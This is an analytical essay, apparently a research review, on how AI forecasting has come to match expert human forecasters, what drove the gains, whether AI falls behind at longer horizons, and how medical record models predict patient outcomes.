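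In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concluded in November that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but not yet on conditional ones, which ask how likely one event is if another happens (for example, a stock-market crash if the Democrats win an election). About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

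Matching experts also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. AI has since solved one of these famous mathematical problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

### Did parity come late?

On the feedback-loop account, AI should match experts later in forecasting than in mathematics or code, because forecasts take longer to check. AI did reach the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad about a year before it matched superforecasters. But the Olympiad is for school pupils, while superforecasters and Pros are among the best adults in their field. A comparison with professional mathematics gives a different result.

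First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, is closer to that standard. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model solved six or seven of ten problems in June 2026. By October the best system solved nine of ten (First Proof, 2026). AI was therefore catching up with expert forecasters at about the same time as it was learning to solve most of these problems. However, the problems were known to have solutions of at most 12 pages, and no human team attempted them under the same conditions.

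Programming is even harder to place on this timeline, because METR's time horizons don't show when AI became as accurate as a team of the best programmers. The claim that forecasting lagged behind mathematics and programming therefore depends on which achievements people compare.

The Metaculus bot team closed almost all of a 20-point gap between the middle of one year and the following spring. On the strict reading of the feedback-loop account, each round of learning needs new outcomes. If those took three months to arrive, a developer could complete only two or three rounds in that time. Such fast improvement counts against the strict reading for delays of weeks or months, at least as a claim about how fast forecasting ability can grow. It fits a looser version, in which models become better forecasters mainly by improving at other tasks that are quick to check.

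The record also fits the task-horizon account. The Pros had up to three days for each question, and de Neufville estimates that AI can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. AI caught up as the tasks it could complete grew from hours to days long. General models, forecasting software and task horizons all improved together, so the timing alone can't show which of them mattered.

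### Earlier parity on data-rich questions

AI matched expert humans on dataset questions about two months before it matched them on market questions. The data-abundance account predicts this gap because a question about a temperature or share price comes with a long series of past values, while many market questions have few close precedents. Delayed verification is a less obvious explanation because both kinds of question include short and long waits.

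But the difference could also come from the human forecasters. A superforecaster working alone has little time to look up hundreds of data series and calculate how often each one rises, whereas a program can do this for every question. AI may therefore have caught up sooner on dataset questions because the human score was easier to match. If a model simply looks up the figures when asked, more training on old examples might not help it. Its advantage would come from data available at the time of the forecast, whereas the data-abundance account is usually about training data.

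The line between the two kinds of question is also blurred. Good Judgment points out that ForecastBench's market questions have included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Past figures help a great deal with both. Everyone also sees a price on market questions but not on dataset questions, so the two dates of parity come from rather different contests.

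Metaculus's results don't show a stable advantage on data-rich questions either. In spring 2026, the bots beat the Pros by 3.5 points on questions with numerical answers, such as the average price of petrol in April, but lost by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions. A year earlier, they had lost by 23.2 points on numerical questions and 14.8 on yes-or-no ones. Both seasons had few numerical questions, and Metaculus advises against reading much into the differences. These results and the gap of only two months on ForecastBench are at best suggestive evidence for the data-abundance account.

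### Parity as a possible ceiling

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that chance limits how accurate anyone can be and that the best human forecasters are already close to that limit. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI should be well ahead of the best humans by mid-2027 if current trends continue, so it should be fairly clear within a year whether Kapoor and Narayanan are right.

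The small change between spring and summer 2026 is equally consistent with a ceiling and with continued progress, since the summer interval is wide enough to include an improvement of several points. If the bots do stop near the human level, the cause will still be unclear, because chance and delay both affect people as well as AI. A clear AI lead on questions that take months to resolve would show that neither chance nor delay holds AI to the human level, at least for waits of that length.

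## What produced the gains in AI forecasting

The feedback-loop account could still explain why forecasting improved quickly if the quick feedback came from other tasks. Developers train models heavily on mathematics and code, which are quick to check, and the reasoning skills models learn there may carry over to forecasting.

### The transfer argument

Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* described two ways AI could progress outside mathematics and code. Developers might find ways to grade answers automatically in other fields, or skills learned in the fields they can already grade might carry over. Toner already saw some carryover. Models trained mainly on mathematics and code had learned to notice mistakes and try again, and to break problems into smaller ones. Both skills should help with forecasting.

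De Neufville changed his mind about AI forecasters for a similar reason. He had doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontiers of human knowledge until they began solving important open problems in mathematics. In *WORLDCUP ARENA*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested six models from different companies on every match of the 2026 football World Cup. They describe the models' forecasting as a by-product of general reasoning and retrieval, and think this is why the models scored almost alike.

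If skills transfer between tasks, AI can improve at a task even when its results take years to arrive, because the delay slows only one way of improving. Anyone who expects AI to stay bad at five-year prognoses because the results take five years would also have to explain why better general reasoning won't help.

Defenders of the argument could also make it impossible to refute by crediting every fast improvement to transfer and blaming every slow one on delay. To be testable, it has to imply that models that get better at mathematics and code also forecast better when nothing else changes. It would be wrong if new models kept improving at both but forecast no better than old ones when given the same instructions and news. It would also fail to explain the recent gains if most of them came from training on the outcomes of forecasts.

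### Different models with the same prompt

Metaculus runs its own bots in a way that comes close to this test. In spring 2026 it entered 65 of them. Nearly all used the same prompt of about 30 lines, which Metaculus has barely changed since 2024, but they had different models or search tools. A typical bot combines five forecasts from its model.

It ranks these bots by peer score, which works like the head-to-head score but compares each bot with the geometric average of all the others. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 10 means the bot assigned the actual outcome about 11% more probability than that average.

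| Model | Average peer score, spring 2026 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 11.3 | 7.2 to 15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 6.4 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.6 | 5.1 to 12.1 |
| o3 | 8.5 | 5.2 to 11.7 |
| GPT-5.2, standard | 6.5 | 3.7 to 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 6.2 | 2.9 to 9.5 |
| GPT-5.1, standard | 4.6 | 1.3 to 7.8 |

Metaculus entered eight models twice, once with a standard setting and once with one that makes the model reason for longer. The longer-reasoning version won all eight times. If the pairs were independent, this would happen by chance only once in 256 tries, but they were not fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions. Both versions of a model were trained on the same data, so training data cannot explain the difference between them. Training on mathematics and code also teaches models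 to make good use of longer reasoning, so these pairs are the tournament's best evidence that skills transfer from those subjects to forecasting.

Progress from one model to the next is harder to interpret because newer models also know more about recent events. Metaculus estimates that the best models' scores with its simple prompt rise by about 0.9 points a month. On Daily Oracle, a test Metaculus cites, accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the models' knowledge aged, and giving them news articles only partly offset the decline. But fresh knowledge can't fully explain the scores, because o3, from April 2025, did about as well in spring 2026 as the high-reasoning version of GPT-5.2, which is eight months newer.

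### Search and combination

Metaculus's simple bots have fallen from near the top of its tournaments, which would not have happened if only the model mattered. Metaculus's best bot came fourth, sixth, first and second in the four seasons up to mid-2025. Its best simple bot then came 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, the first season in which none of Metaculus's bots reached the top ten. Those last two ranks are about the same relative to the size of the field, so the drop had already happened by autumn 2025.

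The better bots have a scaffold, the software that controls what a model searches for, how often it forecasts and how the answers are combined into one probability. Cassi's scaffold splits a question into sub-questions, writes search queries for them, retrieves current information and filters out anything irrelevant or old. Several models make forecasts from what remains, and another model reads their reasoning and gives a final probability. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi kept this design between January and July 2026 but improved how the system gathers and organises information. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a similar system, in which a supervising model reconciles forecasts that disagree.

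In autumn 2025, the top five bots with scaffolds beat a simple bot running GPT-5 by 5 to 11 points a question, a lead that Metaculus equates to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. The spring placings are weaker evidence for scaffolds, because other bot makers could switch to newer models during the season while Metaculus did not change its own bots. Nine of the ten best-placed makers who answered its survey were using GPT-5.4, while Metaculus's best bot used GPT-5.1.

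FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison on past questions. Moving GPT-5.5 from FutureSearch's scaffold to the model developer's improved its error score by 0.009, at about four times the cost. The same change made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8 at a comparable setting, so a scaffold's value depends on the model used with it.

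#### What bot makers report

Surveys of bot builders have not shown which parts of a scaffold matter. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* tested 33 features of bots in the spring 2026 tournament. Using GPT-5.4 had the strongest correlation with a bot's score (0.42), followed by checking similar questions or markets (0.34) and extracting text directly from web pages (0.33). Four features were statistically significant at the usual threshold, but one or two would be expected to be significant by chance, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

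Several findings from the autumn survey also weakened or disappeared in spring.

| Feature of the bot | Correlation with score, autumn 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Limits how extreme its probabilities can be | 0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculates how often similar events happen | 0.38 (prize winners only) | 0.02 |
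| Hours spent building it | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Each survey covered only about 40 bots, so correlations of this size can easily appear in one survey and disappear in the next. The bot makers' own explanations are not much more reliable. Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers* begins with their advice to keep the design simple, but many of them had no way to test their bots with and without a given feature.

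#### How much search and combination add

Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) did run such a test in *LLM-SoccerArena*, where seven models forecast all 104 World Cup matches with and without web search. The Brier score, here summed over a win, a draw and a loss, was 0.535 without search and 0.512 with it, a small but statistically significant improvement. Equal odds on each result would have scored 0.667. About 85% of the models' advantage over equal odds therefore came from what they already knew and the basic details of the match.

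Search can matter far more on other questions. Metaculus reports that removing search from AIA Forecaster in a live test made its Brier score 3.6 times as high. A football team's strength changes slowly, whereas many questions about politics or business depend on something that happened last week. But when Metaculus tested an older model, DeepSeek-R1, with eleven research set-ups, the best was not clearly better than no research.

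Combining forecasts helps less when they are similar. In the football experiment, the seven models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94, and averaging them improved on a typical single model by only 0.005. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding and Guo, 2026) found that four leading models favoured the same result in 92% of matches. At Metaculus, the top two bots combined did about as well against the Pros as the top ten combined. The maker of one bot, nostreambot, included xAI's Grok because its forecasts differ more from those of other models.

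### Training on outcomes

A bot can do well even if its maker hasn't trained a model to forecast. Nostreambot, whose code is public, finished 11th in spring using a combination of commercial models. The winner, GreeneiBot2, also uses commercial models, according to its maker.

Some other leading teams do train models. Mantic, whose bot came fourth, found that its best combination of four models included the one it had trained on outcomes. But Metaculus reported that, as of May 2026, Mantic had not used that combination in live forecasting. Torchcast, which held the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary ranking in July, told the Forecasting Research Institute that it mixes commercial models with its own. That doesn't establish whether Torchcast trained its own models on outcomes or how much they contribute.

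Training on outcomes has so far mainly made small models competitive with much larger ones. Lightning Rod's *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range* describes a specialised forecasting model that runs on a single graphics processor and, the company says, performs well against much bigger ones. In its May review, Metaculus found that models trained only on outcomes had come close to matching an earlier generation of commercial models but had not beaten the best commercial models. How much those models would gain from the same training is an open question.

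Recorded outcomes can also improve a system without changing the model. A developer can compare a bot's past probabilities with what happened and fit a curve that corrects its overconfidence or underconfidence. Metaculus found that this improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. FutureSearch tests each change to its bot on 1,907 past questions. A full run costs about $2,000 and gives results within hours, whereas a live tournament takes months. FutureSearch credits this method with most of the work behind its high rankings. The resulting system beats the best single-model agent in its comparison by 0.010. Even so, hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in spring, and the correlation between testing on past questions and a bot's score was only 0.11.

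The transfer argument has a gap because developers of commercial models publish little about their training. Wang and colleagues state that forecasting football was not a training objective for any of their six models, but outsiders can't check this. If OpenAI or Google had trained its general models on thousands of resolved questions, the gains in Metaculus's same-prompt bots would be indistinguishable from transfer.

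### When more information helps

Models might forecast better simply because they are given more information. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked four models 150 yes-or-no questions from 2025, first with no news and then with up to ten news extracts from before each question was created. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each category of 25 questions.

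| Category | Four models' average, no news | Four models' average, with news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |

News extracts improved models' forecasts about finance and sports but worsened those about technology and entertainment. One question was whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, a model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme. When given news extracts that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, it took MATS to mean the show and answered incorrectly. Another model abandoned a correct forecast about tariffs on China after reading headlines suggesting that an increase was likely.

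GPT-5, the newest of the four models, did not do worse with news in any category. It got 94 answers right without news and 99 with it, while the other three models' average accuracy fell from 64% to 61%. The five-answer gain could be luck, but it is consistent with the transfer argument if better reasoning helps a model judge which news to trust.

The football study by Wang and colleagues is only weak evidence that information hardly matters. They gave every model a file on both teams, and the files almost doubled in total length during the tournament. The models picked the right result 86.5% of the time in the round of 32 but only 8.3% of the time in the semi-finals, when the files were longest. However, there were only two semi-finals, so 8.3% means one correct answer out of twelve, and always backing the bookmaker's favourite would have got both matches wrong.

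Teams are also more evenly matched in later rounds, so results are harder to predict however much the forecaster knows. Over the last 16 matches, the models were right about 40% of the time and the favourite won half. Wang and colleagues never gave a model both a short file and a long file on the same match, so their study didn't measure how much the extra information helped. Schröder and colleagues compared forecasts of the same matches made at different times. With search available, the Brier score was less than 0.01 better for forecasts made two hours before kick-off than for those made at the start of the tournament stage.

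These results matter for the data-abundance account because having a lot of information about a case is different from having many useful past examples. A long file on two evenly matched teams may contain nothing that shows which will win.

### How far the causes can be separated

On Metaculus, the bots gained about 19 points on the Pros between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. At 0.9 points a month, nine months of better models would account for about 8 of those points. Scaffolds apparently added little in the second quarter, when a simple bot came second, but by autumn they were adding 5 to 11 points. Together, better models and scaffolds would account for 13 to 19 points, with neither clearly contributing more. These estimates are rough, partly because the figure for scaffolds comes from the five most successful bots, which probably had some luck. The two causes also overlap,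 because a scaffold that searches repeatedly needs a model that can decide what to look for next.

The gains from better models favour the looser feedback-loop account, especially since longer reasoning helped every model that Metaculus tested with both longer and shorter reasoning. They do not rule out the task-horizon account, because a model that can reason reliably through more steps should also forecast better. The gains from scaffolds fit the task-horizon account best, since repeated searching is a longer task in which each step depends on the last. The gains from training on outcomes favour the data-abundance account, because this training can use old results and improves with more of them. However, it is unknown how much this training contributed to the leading systems' success.

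To test directly whether training on mathematics and code transfers to forecasting, a developer could give one of two identical models extra training in those subjects, train neither on forecasting, and compare their forecasts of the same events.

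## Whether AI falls further behind as the wait gets longer

The evidence that AI matches expert forecasters comes mostly from questions that resolve within a few months. To find out whether longer waits put AI at a disadvantage, researchers would have to vary only the delay, keeping the kind of question and the comparison group the same, and check whether AI's forecasts get worse faster than the group's. AI's scores alone can't show this, because everyone's forecasts are worse for more distant events.

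### What a widening gap would look like

Suppose human experts and an AI system forecast the same kind of event one month and twelve months ahead. The table gives invented Brier scores (lower is better) for two possible results.

| | One month | Twelve months, equal worsening | Twelve months, growing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| AI | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Gap | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

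If AI and the humans worsen equally, the longer wait makes the events harder to predict for both but doesn't put AI further behind. The gap grows if AI loses 0.11 while the humans lose only 0.08.

AI can fall behind in relative terms even when its scores and the humans' worsen by the same amount. A constant 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25. At one month, the humans beat that score by 0.15 and AI beats it by 0.13, which is 87% of the humans' margin. At twelve months, the margins are 0.07 and 0.05, so AI has 71% of the humans' margin. At a long enough delay, the gap may close because neither the humans nor AI can predict anything.

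A widening gap is also hard to detect. If the difference between the two scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting growth in the average gap from 0.02 to 0.05 at twice its standard error would require about 200 unrelated questions at each delay. Detecting growth of 0.01 would require about 1,800 at each delay.

Comparing short-range questions with different long-range ones can give the wrong answer about whether accuracy falls with range. niplav analysed forecasts on Metaculus and another platform, PredictionBook, and found that early predictions were generally less accurate than late ones. But predictions on longer-range questions were slightly more accurate than those on shorter-range questions, although the correlations were close to zero. People may ask easier questions about distant dates. For example, it is easier to forecast whether an asteroid will destroy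 a city by 2035 than whether a share price will rise tomorrow.

The forecasts also need to be made on the same day. If researchers test an old model on later and later events, its knowledge goes out of date, as happened on Daily Oracle, and the drop in accuracy can look like an effect of the longer wait.

### One question, eight deadlines

ForecastBench comes close to the ideal design. As in the Abbeville example, Karger and colleagues set eight deadlines for every question based on a data series: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, and one, three, five and ten years.

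Their results from the July 2024 round combine the four shortest delays. Across these, the superforecasters scored 0.118 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.138. The gap could have been 0.020 at every delay, or it could have grown from, say, 0.005 at one week to 0.035 at six months. Karger and colleagues publish the forecasts with their deadlines, so anyone can calculate the gap at each delay, including one year, since those forecasts came due in July 2025.

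Newer systems are first ranked on forecasts with even shorter waits. The Forecasting Research Institute typically adds a system to its preliminary ranking about ten days after the system submits forecasts, and to the main ranking after 50 days. By day ten, only the one-week deadlines have passed, and by day 50, only the one-week and 30-day deadlines have.

Good Judgment reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary ranking in March 2026, but three had slipped below them by mid-April as more questions resolved. If AI falls further behind on longer-range forecasts, this pattern would follow, because those forecasts come due later. Luck would also explain it, and Good Judgment itself attributes the reversal to noise in a small sample.

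Questions from prediction markets are less useful for this test because each forecaster gives only one probability per question. In the 2024 results, Karger and colleagues provisionally scored unresolved market questions against the crowd's latest estimate. One question asked whether Cavendish bananas would fall below half of world banana exports in any year before 2035, and the crowd put the chance at 48%. A model that also answered 48% would get a perfect provisional score as long as the crowd's estimate didn't change, but its final score would be 0.23 or 0.27, depending on the outcome. These provisional scores measure agreement with other forecasters and can't show how accurate AI is ten years ahead.

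*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a live test of language models on more than 1,300 resolved events, found that they had persistent trouble forecasting shortly before an event was resolved. This may be because people and markets respond to late news faster than models do. If so, AI could be furthest behind them when the wait is shortest.

ForecastBench's records could also test the feedback-loop account's claim about progress, because one-week and one-year outcomes now exist for models from both mid-2024 and late 2025. On the strict reading of that account, the later models should have improved more on one-week questions than on one-year questions, after allowing for how much improvement was possible at each delay. Only the 2024 models can be compared with superforecasters on the same one-year questions, but this test could use a simple statistical forecast as a fixed baseline instead.

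### When a longer forecast is also a longer task

In *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did use a fixed rival of that sort. They gave models the history of a series, such as electricity demand, and asked for its next 30 to 900 values. The rival was a rule that repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, so its forecast for next Monday is last Monday's value. In the table, a score of 1 means an average error equal to the rule's, and lower is better.

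| Forecaster | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialised time-series models | 0.740–0.765 | 0.795–0.811 | 0.823–0.852 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with facts about the future | 0.417 | 0.727 | 0.782 |
| MoiraiAgent, with the same facts | 0.398 | 0.623 | 0.603 |

Both general language models beat the rule on short forecasts but did worse than it on medium and long ones. The specialised models beat the rule at all three lengths, but their lead shrank as the forecasts got longer. At first sight, this fits the widening gap that the feedback-loop account predicts.

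However, Liu and colleagues measure the length of a forecast in steps, and more steps do not always mean a longer wait. For example, 900 readings taken ten minutes apart cover about six days, while 30 daily readings cover a month. The models were also given up to ten times as much history as they had to forecast when the forecast was short, but at most three times as much when it was long. The researchers kept only cases that were hard for specialised models, so the scores do not show how well the models forecast ordinary series.

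The last two rows suggest a different explanation. For these rows, Liu and colleagues gave the models facts from the real future, such as the overall trend and the timing of sudden jumps. This removed much of the uncertainty, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still did far worse on long forecasts than on short ones. MoiraiAgent is the same model with tools for running code and consulting a specialised forecaster. The tools reduced the error by 4.6% on short forecasts and 22.9% on long ones.

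Long forecasts therefore seem to be difficult partly because they require hundreds of consistent numbers, as the task-horizon account would predict. Some uncertainty remained, since many different paths can fit the same overall trend. Yes-or-no questions avoid this difficulty because they need only one number, however distant the date.

### Hurricanes and slow diseases

Forecasters predict a hurricane's position for each of the next several days, so the wait to check a forecast varies within a single storm. The data are also plentiful. Google DeepMind's model learned from decades of archived weather records, according to TechSpot's *Google AI weather model outperforming US supercomputer forecasts*.

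In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported that, up to 6 September, DeepMind's model had been especially strong at four and five days, beating the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. AI's advantage in forecasting hurricane tracks has therefore been larger at longer waits.

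The official forecasters are an unusual rival, though, because they consult computer models and knowingly give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady for people planning evacuations. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its predicted track shifted sharply from one run to the next. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

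DeepMind's model did much worse on storm strength, where it only matched the official forecasts. The storms and the waits were the same for both measures, so delay can't explain why the model lost its lead on this one.

The hurricane results show that AI need not fall behind people as a forecast becomes more uncertain. They can't show what happens when feedback is slow, because even a five-day forecast can be checked within a week. The feedback-loop account would predict rapid progress at all of these delays. The physical laws that govern storms have also stayed the same since the oldest records in the archive, while the forces behind elections or markets may not have.

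Medical records cover much longer waits. Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, used ten years of records on about 1.29 million patients of a New York hospital system. They trained a model to predict what doctors would record at a patient's next visit, then used it without further training to predict who would develop dementia or knee osteoarthritis. They compared it with an older type of AI model, trained separately for each disease and time frame. The table shows each model's AUROC, where higher is better.

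| Disease and time frame | New model | Separately trained rival | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia, 2 years | 0.814 | 0.731 | 0.083 |
| Dementia, 5 years | 0.781 | 0.721 | 0.060 |
| Knee osteoarthritis, 2 years | 0.724 | 0.743 | −0.019 |
| Knee osteoarthritis, 5 years | 0.693 | 0.717 | −0.024 |

Both models ranked patients less well over five years than over two. The new model's ranking worsened more for both diseases, although the difference for osteoarthritis is small enough to be due to chance. This may be because the other model was trained on five-year outcomes, while the new model was trained only on the next visit. If so, training on recorded outcomes helped with the longer wait, as we would expect if replay works.

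The rival had higher average precision in all four comparisons. Average precision depends on how many of the patients that a model ranks as high-risk go on to develop the disease. It doesn't help compare the two delays, because it tends to rise as more patients fall ill, and more fall ill in five years than in two.

The two time frames also overlap. Rajamohan and colleagues left out patients whose disease appeared within a year of the prediction, so the two-year task covers the second year and the five-year task covers the second to the fifth. Most importantly, both forecasters are AI models. Both learned something useful despite a wait of up to five years, but the results don't show whether doctors would have lost more or less accuracy than the models.

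### Forecasts about the years ahead

Bright Line Watch, which has surveyed political scientists about American democracy since 2017, runs forecasting questions on Metaculus about threats to it. Each question covers 2025–2026 and, separately, 2027–2028. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares the Metaculus community's forecasts on these questions with those of three AI forecasters, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch.

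The community and the median AI forecast agreed much more closely about 2027–2028 (correlation 0.88) than about the questions still open for 2025–2026 (0.30). Some of the agreement about 2027–2028 arose because everyone expected certain events that had already happened once to happen again. Without those events, the correlation for that period was 0.65.

Much of the disagreement over near-term questions was about what had already happened. When asked whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign, the community gave 7%, but Preseen gave 100% and FutureSearch 99% because they had found that a recently retired vice admiral was already running for Congress. Metaculus then resolved the question as yes. On whether any state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, Preseen gave 98% and the community 3%, but Bright Line Watch found the evidence insufficient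 to resolve the question.

Both sides could be wrong about 2027–2028 even though they agree. The AI forecasters also differ among themselves. FutureSearch's average probability for that period was 42%, against 34% for Mantic and 31% for Preseen. The community gave a 66% probability that the president's net worth would reach four times its pre-office level, while the three AI systems gave between 14% and 31%.

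Bright Line Watch also asked political scientists about six of the events and adjusted their answers because experts had been too pessimistic in the past. The adjusted expert forecast was close to the community forecast (14% and 17%) on whether two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026, while the AI forecasts ranged from 26% to 42%. But the experts were closer to the AI forecasts on whether the president or another official would direct law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027–2028. The community forecast was 45%, while the expert and AI forecasts ranged from 11% to 24%. It would therefore be hard to choose a single human forecast to compare AI with, even before the outcomes are known.

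The first period ends on 31 December 2026 and the second two years later, so these forecasts will eventually provide a test of whether AI falls further behind as the wait gets longer. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lets readers filter them by period and by whether the outcome is known. It also lists when each forecaster answered. Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June, while the community's date from 11 August. The community therefore had eight more weeks of news, which is over a quarter of the time Mantic had left to forecast in the first period but only 6% in the second. If nobody corrects for this, Mantic's disadvantage could appear to shrink as the wait gets longer.

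Almost no data yet compare AI with people on forecasts that take several years to resolve. People can keep some skill over such periods. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and subject experts both substantially outperformed educated members of the public on questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute compared only groups of people, and the answers may already be in the training data of today's models.

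AI forecasts that are old enough to check came from much weaker models than today's. ForecastBench's first three-year forecasts, including those from GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, come due in July 2027. The results could show whether these models fell further behind the superforecasters on questions with longer waits.

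## Predicting what will happen to patients

Medicine has millions of known outcomes to learn from, unlike long-range forecasting of politics or technology, which has few. Hospitals have recorded what happened to patients for decades, so a model can learn from a ten-year outcome without anyone waiting ten years. If recorded outcomes are a good replacement for new ones, AI should be good at prognosis wherever the records are good. If the strict reading of the feedback-loop account is right, AI should be weak at prognosis when outcomes take years to arrive, even where the records are good.

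### From a medical record to a probability

Epic Systems, an American company that makes software for hospital records, trains models on Cosmos, a collection of anonymised records of more than 300 million patients. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) turn each patient's history into a sequence of tokens, the units that the model takes in and predicts. One token might mark the start of an emergency visit. A diagnosis takes one to three tokens, depending on how specific it is. A blood test takes two, one naming the test and one showing which tenth of all results the patient's result falls into. Other tokens mark the passage of time, from a few minutes to six months.

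The model then learns to predict each token from the ones before it, as a language model does with words, and the correct answer is already in the record. A record that runs from 2012 to 2025 also contains everything the hospitals noted in the ten years after an early visit. However, training scores only predictions of the next event, so a two-year prognosis requires a long chain of predictions.

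To produce that chain, the model starts from the patient's history and picks the next event at random, according to the probabilities it has learned. It adds the event to the history, picks another, and continues until the simulated future is long enough. It then repeats the process many times. If 18 of 100 simulated futures for a patient leaving hospital include another admission within 30 days, the estimated risk is 18%. Some simulations reach their maximum number of tokens before day 30. If that happened to 10 of the 82 futures without a readmission, Waxler and colleagues would leave those 10 out, and the estimate would be 18/90, or 20%.

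An estimate of 18% from 100 simulations has a standard error of about four percentage points. Rare outcomes need more simulations. With 60, the lowest possible estimate above zero is 1.7%, so patients with true risks of 0.2% and 0.8% will usually both get an estimate of zero. Waxler and colleagues tested predictions of new illness on six diseases, each of which fewer than 1.5% of patients developed, and accuracy on these diseases was particularly sensitive to the number of simulations.

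### More records and larger models

Waxler and colleagues trained their models, then called Comet and now Curiosity, on the records of 118 million adults. The error in predicting the next event fell smoothly as they increased model size and the amount of data. Their formulas imply that the best use of 100 times as much computing power is to train a model about 11 times as large on about 11 times as many tokens. As the error fell, accuracy on clinical tasks rose along an S-shaped curve, and most tasks had not yet reached its flat top.

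The researchers compared the models with others trained separately for each of 78 tasks. The largest, with a billion parameters, did as well as the specialised models or better on most tasks. For readmission within 30 days, its AUROC was 0.770, against 0.717 for the best specialised model. But in patients treated for high cholesterol, it predicted every diagnosis tested less well than the specialised models did, and the researchers could not explain why. Simulating whole futures therefore does not always predict an outcome as well as training directly on it.

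Epic made a larger model available in August 2026. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, trained the 4.3-billion-parameter model on 172 million patients' records. They added children's records to the data, along with blood pressure, drug doses and recorded deaths, which made it possible to predict mortality.

| Patients | When the model made the prediction | Death within | AUROC |
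|---|---|---|---|
| In hospice care | On admission | 3 days | 0.837 |
| In hospice care | On admission | 30 days | 0.821 |
| In hospital | On admission | 7 days | 0.916 |
| In hospital | On admission | 30 days | 0.942 |
| Outpatients | At the end of a visit | 1 year | 0.921 |

The model ranked outpatients by their risk of dying within a year better than it ranked hospice patients by their risk of dying within three days. The mix of patients can affect the AUROC more than the length of the forecast does, so this result doesn't show that distant deaths are easier to predict. Outpatients range from healthy young adults to people with advanced cancer, and it is often obvious which of two patients is at greater risk. Hospice patients are harder to rank because nearly all of them are close to death.

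The new model's AUROC for readmission was 0.799, compared with 0.772 for its predecessor in the same test. Its errors in predicting blood-test results were 18% to 46% lower, but it was slightly worse at predicting new cases of asthma. These results don't show how much the additional data helped, because the researchers also changed the model's size, its training and the detail in the records.

All these tests used old records. The mortality predictions started from visits in 2022 and 2023, but the training data included other patients' records up to April 2025. The model could have learned how treatments and epidemics developed after the date of the prediction, which is impossible in a live forecast. Cosmos also lacks records of some deaths outside hospital. If a patient died at home and nobody told the hospital, a correct prediction of death counts as a mistake. Adding more patients would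 not correct this. The problem probably grows with the length of the prediction, since more patients lose touch with the hospital over five years than over a week.

### Predicting disease over decades

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model that predicts more than 1,000 diseases and can simulate a person's health for up to 20 years. The researchers trained it on data from about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. It has only 2.2 million parameters because larger models did no better with that amount of data.

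Delphi-2M predicts a person's next diagnosis and when it will happen. For each person, it estimates a rate for every disease and for death. Suppose the rates for a 60-year-old add up to 0.3 events a year, of which diabetes accounts for 0.03. The next event would then come after 3.3 years on average, with a 10% chance of being diabetes. The model uses these rates to randomly sample an event and a waiting time, then updates the rates and repeats the process.

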